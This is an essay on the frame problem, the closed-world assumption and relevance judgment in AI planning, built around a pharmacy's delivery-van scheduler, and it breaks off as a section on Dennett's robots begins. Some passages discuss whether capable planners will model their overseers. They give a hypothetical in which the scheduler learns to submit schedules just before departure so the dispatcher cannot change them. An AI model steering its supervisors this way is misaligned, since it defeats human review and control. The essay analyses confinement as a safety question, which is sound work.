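# The Frame Problem and Relevance Judgment as Limits on What a Planner Must Model

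## What a planner models, and what confining it would mean

The frame problem is the problem of how a reasoner can work out what an action changes without going through everything the action leaves unchanged. It was first noticed in artificial intelligence, where researchers using logic wanted to state the effects of actions without also listing their many non-effects. Philosophers then took up a broader form of it. People seem able to make decisions based on what matters to the situation without first considering everything that doesn't, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* explains that it is hard to account for how they do this.

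The difficulty applies to any planner, meaning any system that chooses actions by predicting and comparing their consequences. Examples include a chess program and a person working out when to leave for the airport. A planner's world model is whatever it uses to predict the consequences of its actions, whether written by hand or learned from data. Every world model omits nearly everything, but it is much less clear whether the same things will reliably stay omitted as the planner improves.

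### Planning a morning's deliveries

Boutilier, Dean and Hanks (2011) give the standard picture in *Decision-Theoretic Planning*. At any moment the world is in some state s, and the planner chooses an action a from a set of available actions. The state and action determine the probability of each possible next state s′, written P(s′ | s, a). The model also has to allow for changes that happen whatever the planner does. An objective assigns a number to how things turn out, so that the planner can rank its options. The planner looks for the way of acting that maximizes the expected total reward, E[r(s₀, a₀) + r(s₁, a₁) + …].

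A planning program might schedule a pharmacy's six delivery vans, which take a few dozen prescriptions to people's homes each morning. The program can assign an order to a van, change the sequence of stops, or hold a van at the depot. It observes only part of the state: the order list, the vans' GPS positions and a traffic feed. Its objective is a point for every order that arrives on time, minus the cost of driving. At nine o'clock it generates candidate schedules, predicts where each would put the vans by noon and which orders would be late, scores the predictions, and sends the vans out on the best schedule. When a van reports a delay, the program repeats these steps from the van's new position. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) describes the same routine for learned models, in which the planner plans several steps ahead, carries out the first step, observes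 again and replans.

Some variables are clearly part of this task, such as the orders and the positions of the vans. Others are less obviously part of it. A bridge on the way to the northern suburbs may close, and the drivers' shifts end at different times. Neither has anything to do with medicines, but a program that ignores them will schedule deliveries the vans can't make. The dispatcher reads the schedules and can overrule them, so her decisions determine whether a schedule runs. But the pharmacy sees her as outside the task, because it bought the program to route vans, not to manage her.

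### World models that nobody wrote down

In older planning systems, a person chose the variables. Boutilier and colleagues use the example of an office robot that fetches mail and coffee and tidies a lab. Its model has six features, which are the robot's location (five values), the lab's tidiness (five levels), and four yes-or-no facts, such as whether the robot is holding coffee. That makes 5 × 5 × 2⁴ = 400 states. Whoever chose these features judged that others, such as the office's temperature or any carpet, didn't matter.

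A trained neural network comes with no such list, so researchers need a test for whether it holds a world model. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025) propose one in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn*, and illustrate it with a network that drives a robot vacuum cleaner from camera images. The world is a real living room, and the model is a simplified floor plan with the robot's position on it. The network contains that model if some simple function, often a linear one, recovers the floor-plan state from the network's internal activity. The function has to be simple because an elaborate one might construct the floor plan on its own. Accuracy on the task isn't enough, because a lookup table could predict every tic-tac-toe board perfectly, and Li and colleagues see little use in calling that a model of the game.

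One tested case is similar to the pharmacy's vans. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024) examined transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, that had been trained to predict a Manhattan taxi's next turn from its origin, destination and turns so far. The paper found that the street maps implied by their routes bore little resemblance to Manhattan, and concluded that their world models were incoherent. Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, looked inside one of these networks and found a faithful map. From its internal activity they could identify 99.6% of the intersections with at least 90% accuracy. They then edited the network's record of the taxi's position, placing it next to the destination. For 99.3% of the intersections they could test, the network's next predicted turn reached the destination from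 the new position in at least one ride. So the network also uses its map. Many of the bad routes came from situations that training had hardly covered, when the taxi was late in a ride but still far from its destination. There, the signal for the taxi's position weakened and the network confused one corner with another.

That map contains intersections and streets, but no one has shown that it contains traffic lights or passengers. The training data included only origins, destinations and turns, so one would expect the model to be narrow.

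A system that represents its surroundings is planning only if it uses that representation to choose its actions. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, studied a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which a bad push can leave a box stuck for good. Its designers trained it with rewards and gave it no explicit world model. The researchers could tell from its internal activity which directions it was going to push boxes many moves later. They saw it abandon planned routes that turned out to be blocked, and when they altered its internal plans, its moves changed accordingly. A planner can therefore develop a world model that no engineer designed.

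There is also a mathematical argument that a sufficiently broad competence requires a world model. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove it with a kind of forced bet, which the bridge can illustrate. Suppose an attempt to cross succeeds with probability p. Offer the agent two goals and let its first move commit it to one of them: either at most k of its next m attempts succeed, or more than k do. A competent agent takes the likelier goal. Repeat the offer for every k from 0 to m, and the point at which the agent changes sides lies near pm. An outsider who sees nothing but the agent's choices can thus estimate p. The error is at most

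√( 2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ),

where n is the longest chain of subgoals the agent can handle and δ is the largest fraction by which its success rate falls short of the best possible. With p at one half and δ at 0.1, chains of 51 subgoals bring the error down to about 0.11, and chains of 201 to about 0.05. Agents that aim only at the very next state escape the result, since their choices need reveal nothing about p.

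Richens and colleagues note that their proof shows the information is present in the agent's behaviour, but not that the agent plans with it. They also assume an agent that sees the whole state and never randomizes. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, removes both assumptions for agents with δ below one half, but cautions that the partly observed version may fail once slowness is penalized, as it certainly would be for a pharmacy. For the vans there is a further limit, since bets about the bridge show what the agent must know about the bridge but not whether it must know anything about the dispatcher.

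### Why the model has to be small

Suppose the pharmacy asked for a program that represents everything. Each yes-or-no variable doubles the number of possible states, so ten variables give 1,024 states and forty give 2⁴⁰, about 1.1 trillion. Six vans that are either out or at the depot, one bridge that is open or closed, and thirty-three orders that have or haven't arrived use up forty variables without recording which street any van is on. A computer that checked a billion states a second would take about eighteen minutes to go through every state of forty variables and about 38 million years for eighty.

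This count somewhat overstates what a planner must handle, because a planner needn't list states one at a time. Boutilier and colleagues survey methods that describe states by their features and exploit the problem's structure. If the position of van 2 has no bearing on whether order 17 is ready, the model can handle the two separately, which can make the problem far smaller. But someone, or some learning process, still has to judge first that the van's position has no bearing on the order.

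Better hardware would not remove the need for such judgments. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) restates Javed and Sutton's big world hypothesis, which holds that in many decision problems the agent is orders of magnitude smaller than its environment. A planner that is part of the world it models faces a stricter limit, which *Embedded Agency* (2019) puts as "An agent can't fit inside its own head." The pharmacy's program runs on a computer in the same town as the vans, and what it computes affects what the drivers do. A model exact in every detail would have to include the program, and therefore itself.

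How much a planner needs to represent also depends on how far ahead it looks. Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues illustrate this in *The World Is Bigger!* (2025) with Conway's Game of Life, a grid of black and white cells in which a cell's next colour depends on its own colour and those of its eight neighbours. Predicting a cell's colour two steps ahead requires knowing the 24 cells around it, and three steps ahead requires 48. Something similar is probably true for the vans, although streets are less regular than grids. The nearest few roads are enough to predict the next five minutes, but a schedule for the whole day might depend on the weather or on how many patients the hospital sends home after lunch.

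### Representing, steering and affecting

"What the planner deals with" can mean at least three things. A planner's *model scope* is the set of variables it represents when it plans. Its *steering scope* is the set of variables it acts to change. Its *effect scope* is the set of variables its actions actually change, whether or not it represents them.

The positions of the vans belong to all three scopes. The bridge belongs only to the model scope, because the program predicts closures and routes around them, but nothing it does opens or shuts the bridge. If double-parked vans hold up buses on a narrow street and the program has no variable for buses, the buses' delay belongs only to the effect scope. A planner can also steer something without affecting it. If the program texts patients to ask them to be home by noon and they all ignore the message, it has represented their whereabouts and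 acted to change them, with no effect.

The program might have no variable for the dispatcher and still affect her, if she stops reading its schedules closely after a month of good ones. It might instead predict that she takes one van at three o'clock for the hospital run, and leave slack for that. She is then in its model scope, but the program is only adapting to her. It would be steering her if it learned that schedules it submits two minutes before departure never come back with changes, and started submitting all of them that late.

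Steering and side effects can look alike from the outside. A definition in *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) separates them by what the agent would do if the effect were going to happen anyway. Suppose the dispatcher was certain to approve the schedule whenever it arrived. If submitting it early would then score at least as well, the late submission was a means of influencing her. If the buses were going to be delayed anyway, the program would gain no reason to change its routes, because the delay was never what made those routes attractive.

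Work on the incentives of AI systems makes similar distinctions. *Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact* (2020) separates the variables an agent has reason to respond to, like the bridge, from those it has reason to control, like the vans. *Agent Incentives* (2021) applies the idea to a system that recommends content and earns reward for clicks. The system has an incentive to shift users' opinions because doing so can bring in more clicks. Rewarding it for predicted clicks instead can remove that incentive. Opinions may still drift as people read what the system recommends, in which case they are outside its steering scope but still in its effect scope. However, these analyses only sort the variables in a diagram that a person has drawn, so they can't show whether a learned planner represents something the diagram omits.

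*Confinement* means keeping a capable planner's model scope and steering scope inside a chosen domain. The pharmacy might allow its program orders, vans, bridges and shifts, but exclude the dispatcher. The definition leaves out effects, since the vans will hold up buses whatever the program represents. It specifies a capable planner because it is easy to confine a program by making it bad at its job. A program given only a list of addresses will never model the dispatcher, but it will also send vans to a closed bridge.

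### What ignoring most of the world might buy

A good planner has to ignore almost everything, but that doesn't by itself make it easy to confine, because what it can ignore depends on the task. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a robot that takes a cup from a cupboard. If the robot is making tea, it matters that the cup is now within reach of the teapot, and if it is cleaning the cupboard, that the shelf under the cup is now bare. The pharmacy's program can leave out the colour of the vans because colour doesn't affect deliveries, but the dispatcher's decisions do. She is outside the task only because the pharmacy defined it that way.

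A competent planner must ignore most of the world, but this can be read in two ways. The pressure to keep models small may hold a capable planner inside its domain, roughly as its designers drew it. Or the planner may model anything, from any domain, that improves its results enough to justify representing it. The AI researchers Richard Ngo and Eliezer Yudkowsky have disagreed on this question. On both readings, the program will ignore the colour of the vans, but they differ on whether it will model the dispatcher.

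A narrow task can itself make an AI planner safer if it keeps the planner's model narrow, because a planner that does not represent the people overseeing it cannot deliberately plan around them. A planner that does represent them may calculate that it will score better if they don't intervene. If capable planners widen their models whenever doing so improves their results, developers who want confinement will have to build it in and check that it holds. They may have to do this in systems that, according to Richens and colleagues, have more information about their environment than their supervisors do.

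## The frame problem in logic

In the 1960s, some AI researchers wanted a planner to hold logical sentences about the world and about what each action does, and to carry out a plan once it had proved that the plan would reach the goal. In *Some Philosophical Problems from the Standpoint of Artificial Intelligence*, McCarthy and Hayes (1969) tried this on a phone call in which one person looks up another's number in the phone book and then dials it. They wrote down seven premises, including that the caller has a telephone and that the other person is at home. They found that these didn't prove that the two would end up talking, because they didn't rule out that looking up the number made the telephone disappear.

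They completed the proof by adding that looking up a number leaves both facts as they were. But they called such additions "quite ad hoc" and saw that a longer plan would need a great many of them. They named this the frame problem. In *The Frame Problem Today*, McCarthy (1987) wrote that the name comes from the coordinate frames of geometry and that "persistence problem" might have been better.

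### Painting an object and moving it

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy has a smaller example. An object A is red and in the house. Someone paints it blue and then moves it to the garden. The planner has one effect axiom for each action:

- After Paint(x, c), object x has colour c.
- After Move(x, p), object x is at position p.

The starting situation is S₀, the situation after the painting is S₁, and the one after the move is S₂. The planner can prove from the first axiom that A is blue in S₁, but not that A is still in the house, because the axiom doesn't mention position. From the second axiom, it can prove only that A is in the garden in S₂. It can't prove that A is still blue, because neither axiom rules out that moving an object changes its colour.

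Two *frame axioms*, which state what an action leaves alone, repair this:

- If x has colour c before Move(x, p), it has colour c afterwards.
- If x is at position p before Paint(x, c), it is at position p afterwards.

The first axiom lets the planner prove the missing conclusion, that A is blue in S₂ because it was blue in S₁. The second lets it prove that A stays in the house while being painted. If there were another object B, the planner would need further axioms to prove that painting or moving A does not affect B.

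Two actions and two properties make four pairs. Two are effects, and the other two need frame axioms. The pharmacy's delivery program, if built this way with 20 kinds of action and 50 properties, would have 1,000 pairs. If each action changed five properties, 100 pairs would be effects and the other 900 would need frame axioms. In general, the number of frame axioms for M actions and N properties is M × N minus the number of effects, which is almost M × N when most actions leave most properties alone. Adding a fifty-first property could require 20 more axioms, one for each action that doesn't change it.

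McCarthy considered this infeasible for a general database of common sense. He also thought people's behaviour showed it was unnecessary, since we aren't conscious of large numbers of such facts and don't recite them when we tell someone what an action does.

### Why classical logic can't state the default

It would be easier to replace the 900 axioms with a single rule, the *common sense law of inertia*, under which an action leaves a property unchanged unless there is evidence to the contrary. Classical logic can't express this rule because it is monotonic, which means that adding a premise never removes a conclusion. Suppose the planner has proved that A is still blue after the move, and then learns that the move dropped A into a pot of white paint. It should withdraw the first conclusion. In classical logic it keeps that conclusion and adds the new one, so A is both blue and white all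 over, a contradiction from which every sentence follows.

The designer could add exceptions to the frame axiom but could not list them all. The axiom might say that moving an object preserves its colour unless the object lands in a pot of paint, but the object might also land in a bucket of bleach or brush against a freshly painted fence.

Researchers therefore developed *non-monotonic* logics, in which new information can cancel an old conclusion. McCarthy's version uses a predicate Ab, for "abnormal", and one general axiom:

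Holds(f, s) ∧ ¬Ab(f, e, s) → Holds(f, result(e, s))

If fact f is true in situation s, and event e does not make f abnormal there, then f is still true after e. The planner then applies *circumscription*, which roughly means assuming no more abnormality than the axioms require. It considers every history (a complete account of what is true in each situation) that fits the axioms, and discards any that has all the abnormalities of another plus at least one more. It then accepts whatever is true in all the remaining histories.

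### The Yale shooting problem

Hanks and McDermott (1986), in *Default Reasoning, Nonmonotonic Logics, and the Frame Problem*, tested this on a very short story. A person is alive. Someone loads a gun, waits a while, and shoots him. The axioms state that loading a gun makes it loaded, and that shooting someone with a loaded gun kills him, which is abnormal with respect to his staying alive. No axiom gives waiting any effect. The person should obviously end up dead, but two histories survive circumscription:

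| | Intended history | Unintended history |
|---|---|---|
| After loading | alive, gun loaded | alive, gun loaded |
| After waiting | alive, gun loaded | alive, gun no longer loaded |
| After shooting | dead | alive |
| The one abnormality | the shot ends his being alive | the wait ends the gun's being loaded |

In the second history, the gun unloads itself during the wait. That is absurd, but it takes only one abnormality, and so does the history in which the person dies. Every history must contain at least one of these two abnormalities, because the gun either stays loaded until the shot or doesn't. Circumscription gives no reason to prefer one history to the other, so the planner can't conclude whether the person survives.

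Hanks and McDermott got the same result in two other non-monotonic logics. They worked at Yale, and their example became famous as the Yale shooting problem, especially through a revised version of the paper, *Nonmonotonic logic and temporal projection* (1987). Lifschitz recounts in *The Dramatic True Story of the Frame Default* that McCarthy's own example of moving and painting blocks also had unintended histories.

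Yoav Shoham proposed choosing the history in which abnormalities happen as late as possible. The gun then stays loaded through the wait, and the shot kills. But Hanks and McDermott pointed out that this preference wouldn't suit every story. If several years passed before the shot, it would be reasonable to assume the gun was no longer loaded. They also objected that the preference, rather than circumscription, now determined the conclusions. Circumscription was supposed to be a general way of jumping to sensible conclusions, but someone first had to decide which conclusions were sensible and then adjust the logic to produce them. This seems a fair objection. People know that guns don't unload themselves during a short wait because they know about guns, and counting abnormalities doesn't supply that knowledge.

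### Successor state axioms

In 1991 Raymond Reiter published a solution that stays within classical logic. Brachman and Levesque (2003), in *Knowledge Representation and Reasoning*, explain it with objects that break. The designer first collects every effect axiom that concerns the property. A fragile object breaks when a robot drops it, any object breaks when a bomb next to it explodes, and a repaired object is no longer broken. The designer then assumes that this list is complete, so that nothing else can break or mend an object. Everything on the list now fits into one *successor state axiom*:

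Broken(x, do(a, s)) ≡
  ∃r [a = drop(r, x) ∧ Fragile(x)]
  ∨ ∃b [a = explode(b) ∧ NextTo(b, x, s)]
  ∨ [Broken(x, s) ∧ ¬∃r (a = repair(r, x))]

Here do(a, s) is the situation that results from doing action a in situation s. The axiom means that x is broken after action a in exactly three cases: a was some robot r dropping x, and x was fragile; a was some bomb b exploding next to x; or x was already broken and a wasn't a repair of x.

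Making a phone call doesn't drop, explode or repair anything, so a broken vase stays broken and an intact vase stays intact, and nobody has to write a frame axiom about phones. A similar axiom for colour would state that an object is blue after an action if the action painted it blue, or if it was blue before and the action didn't paint it another colour. Moving A to the garden doesn't paint it, so A is still blue there. The method also gives the right answer for the Yale story. Waiting is not on the list of actions that unload a gun, so the gun stays loaded and the person dies.

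For the pharmacy's program, 50 successor state axioms would replace the 900 frame axioms. The designer would also need 20 axioms stating when each action is possible, and some stating that actions with different names are different. The successor state axioms would be short, each mentioning two actions on average, because the 100 effects are spread over 50 properties.

The saving depends on the assumption that the list of effects is complete, which is similar to the rule that treats whatever is unstated as false. A designer who later remembers the pot of paint can't just add a sentence about it, because that would contradict the colour axiom. She has to correct the list and regenerate the axiom. The planner avoids having to withdraw conclusions only because a person revises its premises. Brachman and Levesque add that the method in this form can't handle an action with an uncertain result,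 such as flipping a coin.

### Indirect effects and unlisted preconditions

When a van leaves the depot, the parcels inside it leave too. If the axiom for a parcel's location lists only loading and unloading as actions that change it, the planner will prove that the parcel is still at the depot. This is the *ramification problem*, the difficulty of accounting for an action's indirect effects. The designer could add driving to the parcel axiom, but would then have to do the same for the ice pack inside the parcel and the label on the outside, which also move.

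Lifschitz gives the example of the RCS Advisor, a program that checked whether the Space Shuttle could still manoeuvre in space after several parts of its control system had failed. Flipping a switch directly changes only the switch's position, and its other effects follow from how the system is built. The program's developers stated the direct effect and derived the rest from rules about the system. To do this, they used an earlier idea of Reiter's, the "frame default" of 1980. If a property held before an action, and assuming that it still holds contradicts nothing, the planner concludes that it still holds. Lifschitz notes that the reasoning behind successor state axioms is harder to extend to indirect effects.

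The Yale shooting problem cast doubt on the frame default, although Hanks and McDermott had not tested Reiter's form of it. In 1987 researchers noticed that the programming language Prolog already did much of the reasoning the default required, and faster programs for that reasoning followed. By 2001, in Lifschitz's judgement, the default's reputation had fully recovered.

The *qualification problem* is the problem of specifying everything that must be true for an action to succeed. In McCarthy and Hayes's example of a phone call, someone may have torn the page out of the phone book or inked out the number, the caller may be blind, or the phone system may be out of order. The designer could add a condition to rule out each of these, but McCarthy and Hayes wrote that "we can think of as many additional difficulties as we wish". According to course notes from York University, people assume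 none of these exceptions applies unless they know otherwise, and the question is how a machine could do the same. McCarthy and Hayes suggested letting the planner reason that a call to someone at home *normally* gets through, and so probably will, unless it has been told that the phones are down. They warned that the idea was very tentative. Successor state axioms don't help, because the conditions for an action are in a separate axiom, and someone still has to decide what goes into it.

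### Letting sleeping dogs lie

A program can take a long time to use even a short list of axioms. In *From Situation Calculus to Fluent Calculus*, Thielscher (1999) separates the problem of representing what stays the same from the problem of inferring it, and successor state axioms solve only the first. To update its whole description of the world after one action, the pharmacy's program would have to work through all 50 axioms, even though 45 properties hadn't changed.

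Most symbolic AI programs avoid this with what Drew McDermott called the "sleeping dog" strategy. The program keeps one record of the current situation. After each action, it overwrites the entries that the action is known to change, without checking the others. McCarthy and Hayes had already suggested something similar when they compared an action to an assignment statement in a computer program, which gives one variable a new value and leaves the rest as they were. With this strategy, the pharmacy's program would update only five entries after each action, even if the record had 50,000.

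A program may miss a change in something it didn't look at. A robot that takes a cup out of a cupboard will update its record of where the cup is and what the cupboard contains. If the cup held a spoon, and the robot's goal had nothing to do with spoons, its record may still place the spoon in the cupboard, an error that makes no difference until the robot needs a spoon.

### What the solutions take for granted

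The AI researcher Murray Shanahan, who wrote the Stanford Encyclopedia's entry, judges the logical frame problem "more-or-less solved", and Lifschitz's history supports him. Chow (2013), in *What's the Problem with the Frame Problem?*, calls this "perhaps debatable" but doesn't argue the point, because his interest is the philosophers' wider problem. Shanahan's judgement looks right for the question that McCarthy and Hayes asked. Designers can now describe what an action changes without listing everything it doesn't, and have done so for equipment as complicated as the Space Shuttle's.

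But all these methods begin after someone has chosen the actions and properties. Brachman and Levesque state that their basic version excludes unobserved actions by other agents and unnamed events. If the designer of the pharmacy's program didn't include bridge closures, the bridge will be open in every proof, even if the real bridge is closed.

Even the law of inertia, the assumption that most actions leave most things unchanged, depends on which properties are listed. The philosopher Jerry Fodor made this point with an invented property. A particle is a "fridgeon" whenever Fodor's fridge is switched on, so switching the fridge off changes a property of every particle in the universe. Logicians can write that change in one line, so it causes them no technical trouble. But the law is true only if the list of properties is sensible, and it is no help in drawing up that list.

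A logical version of the pharmacy's program could therefore represent only what its designer's vocabulary could express. If that vocabulary had no term for the dispatcher, the program would never represent her, however many schedules it planned. If it included whether she had approved the schedule, the axioms would carry that fact forward from one action to the next, just as they would the position of a van. The solutions to the logical frame problem explain how to keep a model up to date, but the designer must first decide whether to include the dispatcher.

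## The closed-world assumption

Successor state axioms work only if the designer's list of effects is complete. Assuming that it is complete is one case of a broader rule, the *closed-world assumption*, under which a system assumes that anything it hasn't been told and can't derive is false or doesn't exist. Reiter's *On Closed World Data Bases* (1977) explains the rule with a database of four teachers and three students. Teacher a teaches students A and B, teacher b teaches B, teacher c teaches C, and teacher d has no entry.

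If a database of who teaches whom doesn't pair teachers c and d with student B, anyone reading it would conclude that they don't teach B. Classical logic doesn't allow that conclusion, because a statement's absence from the database doesn't prove it false. To get the right answer, someone would have to add eight negative facts, one for each teacher and student who aren't paired. Reiter notes that negative facts usually far outnumber positive ones. Airlines therefore list only the flights that exist, and a customer who finds no entry connecting Vancouver with Toulouse concludes that there is no such flight.

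Formally, for every relation P and every combination of names c, if P(c) doesn't follow from the database, the system adds ¬P(c). Programs rarely write these additions out, and instead try to prove P(c) and answer that it is false if they fail. This is called *negation as failure*, and Prolog uses it.

The rule gives wrong answers when the database has gaps. If nobody knows whether a teaches C, the missing entry counts as a no. The rule can also produce a contradiction. Suppose the pharmacy has recorded that order 17 is in van 2 or van 3, but not which. The system can't prove that the order is in van 2, so it concludes that the order isn't there, and it concludes the same about van 3. Reiter proved that this contradiction can't arise in a database that contains only plain facts and rules that each derive one fact from others.

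### Facts, objects and changes

People often use the one name for three different assumptions:

- Unstated facts are false.
- Unnamed objects don't exist.
- Unlisted actions and effects can't occur.

Reiter (1981), in *Towards a Logical Reconstruction of Database Theory*, separates the assumption about objects, which he calls *domain closure*, from the assumption about facts. The teacher example needs both. If the school had a fifth teacher whom the database didn't name, "c and d" would be an incomplete answer, even if every fact about the four named teachers was correct. A database that only answers questions doesn't need the assumption about actions and effects, which matters only once something can change.

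A planner can be right about one of these and wrong about the others. The pharmacy may know exactly which orders are in which vans at nine o'clock, but a new order could still arrive at ten, and a road crew could close the bridge.

### A delivery in STRIPS and PDDL

Fikes and Nilsson (1971), in *STRIPS*, described a planner for a robot that moved around and rearranged objects. They defined each action by a precondition, a list of facts to delete and a list of facts to add. A pharmacy delivery in this format would be:

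deliver(order, van, home)
- Preconditions: At(van, home), In(order, van)
- Deletions: In(order, van)
- Additions: At(order, home)

Suppose van 2 is at 9 Elm Street with order 17 inside, and van 3 is at the depot. Both preconditions for delivering order 17 hold, so the planner can apply the action. It deletes the fact that the order is in van 2 and adds the fact that the order is at 9 Elm Street. Van 3 stays at the depot because its location is in neither the delete list nor the add list, so nobody has to write a frame axiom for it.

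The format assumes that an action has no effects beyond those on its lists. The original STRIPS program didn't assume that unstated facts were false, however. It stored the world as logical formulas and used a theorem prover to check preconditions, so a missing fact was merely unproved. Later planners often replaced the formulas with a plain set of facts. In this version, which the lecture slides *planning representation and complexity* define, a fact is true if it is in the current set s and false otherwise. An action changes the set to

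s′ = (s − deletions) ∪ additions.

PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language, extends this approach and includes all three assumptions. Ghallab, Howe and colleagues wrote its first manual, *PDDL* (1998), for a planning competition. A domain file gives the predicates (the properties and relations that facts can use) and the actions, and a problem file gives the objects, the starting facts and the goal. Any fact missing from the starting list counts as false unless the domain file declares the domain open-world. An action can change only the predicates it mentions. The only objects are those that the two files introduce.

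Designers can still describe complicated changes, but they have to think of the rule for each one first. In the manual's main example, moving a briefcase also moves everything inside it. The same kind of rule would make parcels move with a van.

These files fix everything the planner can consider. A simple version of the pharmacy's program might have 6 vans, 33 orders and 34 places (the depot and one home per order). If the only predicates are a van being at a place, an order being in a van and an order being at a place, there are 6 × 34 + 33 × 6 + 33 × 34 = 1,524 possible facts. A faster computer could search through more combinations of these facts but could not add new ones.

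The planner has no way to represent that a patient is out or that a neighbour could take the parcel, so it doesn't treat these possibilities as false. If the designer had included a predicate for the dispatcher's approval but hadn't listed her approval among the starting facts, the planner would treat the approval as not given.

### Planners that can look things up

Nobody can list every file on a large computer system in advance, so Golden, Etzioni and Weld (1994), in *Omnipotence Without Omniscience*, built a planner for the Unix operating system that treated missing facts as unknown. As a result, if someone asked the planner to protect every file in a folder, it couldn't tell when it had found them all, and it wasted time looking for information it already had.

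Their solution was to record where the planner's knowledge was complete. For example, the Unix command *ls -a*, which lists every file in a folder, is a *sensing action*, meaning that it gathers information without changing the world. After running it, the planner stores the file names and a note that the list for that folder is complete. When the planner later needs to know whether a file is in the folder, it first looks for a stored answer. If it finds none, it concludes that the file is absent if it has the note, and treats the answer as unknown if it doesn't. The planner thus makes a closed-world assumption about that folder but not about the rest of the system.

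The planner also has to detect when a note goes out of date. If it knows the length of every file in a folder and then compresses one, it no longer knows every length. The same may happen when it moves a new file into the folder.

Golden and colleagues tested the planner on 22 file-handling problems, nine of which had no solution. With the notes, it examined 420 plans and took 109 seconds of computing time. Without them, it examined 3,707 plans, took 966 seconds and ran out of time on eight problems. Their longer treatment is *Sound and Efficient Closed-World Reasoning for Planning* (1997). The 1994 planner assumed that nothing outside its control would make its information wrong. That assumption didn't hold in the pharmacy, where a list of orders that was complete at ten might be incomplete a minute later.

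Other planners work with objects that nobody named beforehand. *Efficient Open World Reasoning for Planning* describes one built into a writing assistant that finds and downloads papers for an author. *EvoPlan* (2026) tested a planner on 134 simulated household tasks where it had to explore to find the objects it needed. The planner solved 98.5% of the tasks within 50 steps.

These planners drop the closed-world assumptions about facts and objects, but their list of actions and predicates can stay closed. The Unix planner could discover a file it had never encountered because its designers had given it predicates for files. They had given it none for people's reactions, so it could not discover that moving files annoyed a colleague.

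### Language models that write the domain

Language models can now write domain files. They do well when the domain already exists and they only have to write the goal. Balyo, Chrpa and Youngblood (2026), in *Which LLM is Best for Translating Natural Language Goals to PDDL*, had six models translate video-game testers' goals into PDDL, and all six were right more than 92% of the time.

Writing a whole domain is harder. *Text2World* (Hu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gave 16 models plain descriptions of 101 domains. The descriptions named the predicates and actions, and the models had to work out the preconditions and effects. The researchers compared the results with reference files using F1, a score out of 100 that falls when a model omits conditions or adds wrong ones. The best model, DeepSeek-R1, scored 57.6 on preconditions and 58.8 on effects. Syntax errors explain part of the shortfall,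 since only 72.3% of its files were valid PDDL. Invalid files appear to have scored zero, so the valid ones must have averaged about 80. The researchers also checked another model's errors by hand and found that most were omissions of necessary preconditions or effects.

Checking and revising the files helps more with syntax than with content. *Agent2World* (2025) used the same benchmark and had several copies of a small model, GPT-4.1-mini, write, test and repair each domain. This raised the share of valid files from 45.5% to 93.1%. The score for preconditions rose from 33.9 to 63.7, but among valid files it seems to have fallen from about 75 to 68, perhaps because the valid files now included harder domains.

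A file can differ from the reference and still be correct, so running the plans is more informative. Laule, Hauswirth and colleagues (2026) did this in *PDDLCoder* for 106 problems from four domains. Their system had to invent the predicates as well as the preconditions and effects. It could check its syntax, run a conventional planner and have a language model review the resulting plan. With the open-weight model DeepSeek v4 Flash, 95 plans worked, 9 failed when the researchers ran them in a simulator, and 2 problems produced no plan. With the weaker Gemma 4 31B, 31 plans failed.

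Most of those nine failures were probably correct solutions to an incorrect model. In one domain, a robot arm sorts rings onto pegs, and language models often left out the rule that a ring can't move while another is on top. A conventional planner will then move the lower ring, because nothing in the file prevents it. When Laule and colleagues removed the plan reviewer, success in this domain fell from 93.3% to 40%. The best models of late 2026 would probably do better than the open-weight ones in this test, but a planner still can't tell from the file alone that a rule is missing.

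Gaps can also remain after a domain passes its tests. *UniDomain* (2025) built domains from recordings of robots at work. Of the drafts that failed, 39% lacked a critical action. A correction loop repaired every draft, but when robots used the finished domains, a third of the planning failures still came from missing actions or predicates.

Some systems use a language model to fill such gaps. *Enhancing Cognitive Robotics with Commonsense through LLM-Generated Preconditions and Subgoals* (2025) describes a test in which a robot had to heat soup, but its domain had no action for turning on the microwave. Although its prompt didn't mention kitchens, the language model identified the missing action and proposed a plan that used it. In *Planning Commitment of LLM under Partial Observability* (2026), a language model rewrites its own domain and problem files as new observations come in. *LLM-Only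 PDDL Domain Repair with Open-Weight Models* (2026) uses stricter instructions, which allow a model to correct preconditions and effects but not to introduce new predicates or constants.

Other systems have the language model predict what each action does. *ProRAC* (2025) found that its models sometimes changed the states of objects that had nothing to do with the action, and sometimes missed indirect effects. The models also added preconditions, which ruled out actions that should have been possible. In STRIPS, anything not listed in an action's effects stays the same automatically, but a language model can get this wrong at any step.

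### How well the assumption confines a planner

In chess the closed-world assumption is true. A piece that isn't on the board is out of play, and only a legal move changes the position. A program that searches through legal moves can become far stronger than any person while representing only chess. It might win more often if it knew that its opponent was tired, but searching through chess positions will never produce a variable for tiredness. Fikes and Nilsson contrasted games, where a simple table can usually represent the state, with robot problems, which need many facts.

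A hand-written delivery model confines the planner's search just as exactly, and so limits what the planner can control. But the closed-world assumption is false of the town, where things missing from the model can still affect deliveries. After a few vans have met a closed bridge, the pharmacy will want to add bridges to the model, and perhaps later the dispatcher's approval.

The names in the file can also make the model look narrower than it is. If the designer includes an Approved predicate and an action for submitting a schedule late that makes Approved true, the planner will submit schedules late whenever that helps. It will then influence the dispatcher's decision even though no object in the model represents her.

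A learned model, like the Sokoban network's, may have no list to read. A domain that a language model writes is easier to inspect, since the pharmacy can read the file. A conventional planner can't go beyond what is in that file, so its limits depend on who may change it. If the dispatcher kept rejecting schedules and the program prompted a language model to identify what was missing, the model could add her approval just as it added the microwave's switch.

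The pharmacy could have a simple program compare each new file with a list of permitted predicates and objects, and reject any additions. That would keep the dispatcher out, but it would also block a useful new predicate for bridge closures. The program would check only the file, so the language model could still draw on whatever it had learned about dispatchers when deciding what to write.

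## Fodor's argument that anything can be relevant to anything

If the pharmacy's program sends vans to closed bridges because its file doesn't mention bridges, we can give it more facts, but it then has to find the few that matter to each decision in time to use them. In *Cognitive Wheels* (1984), the philosopher Daniel Dennett illustrates how hard this is with a story about three robots.

### Three robots and a bomb

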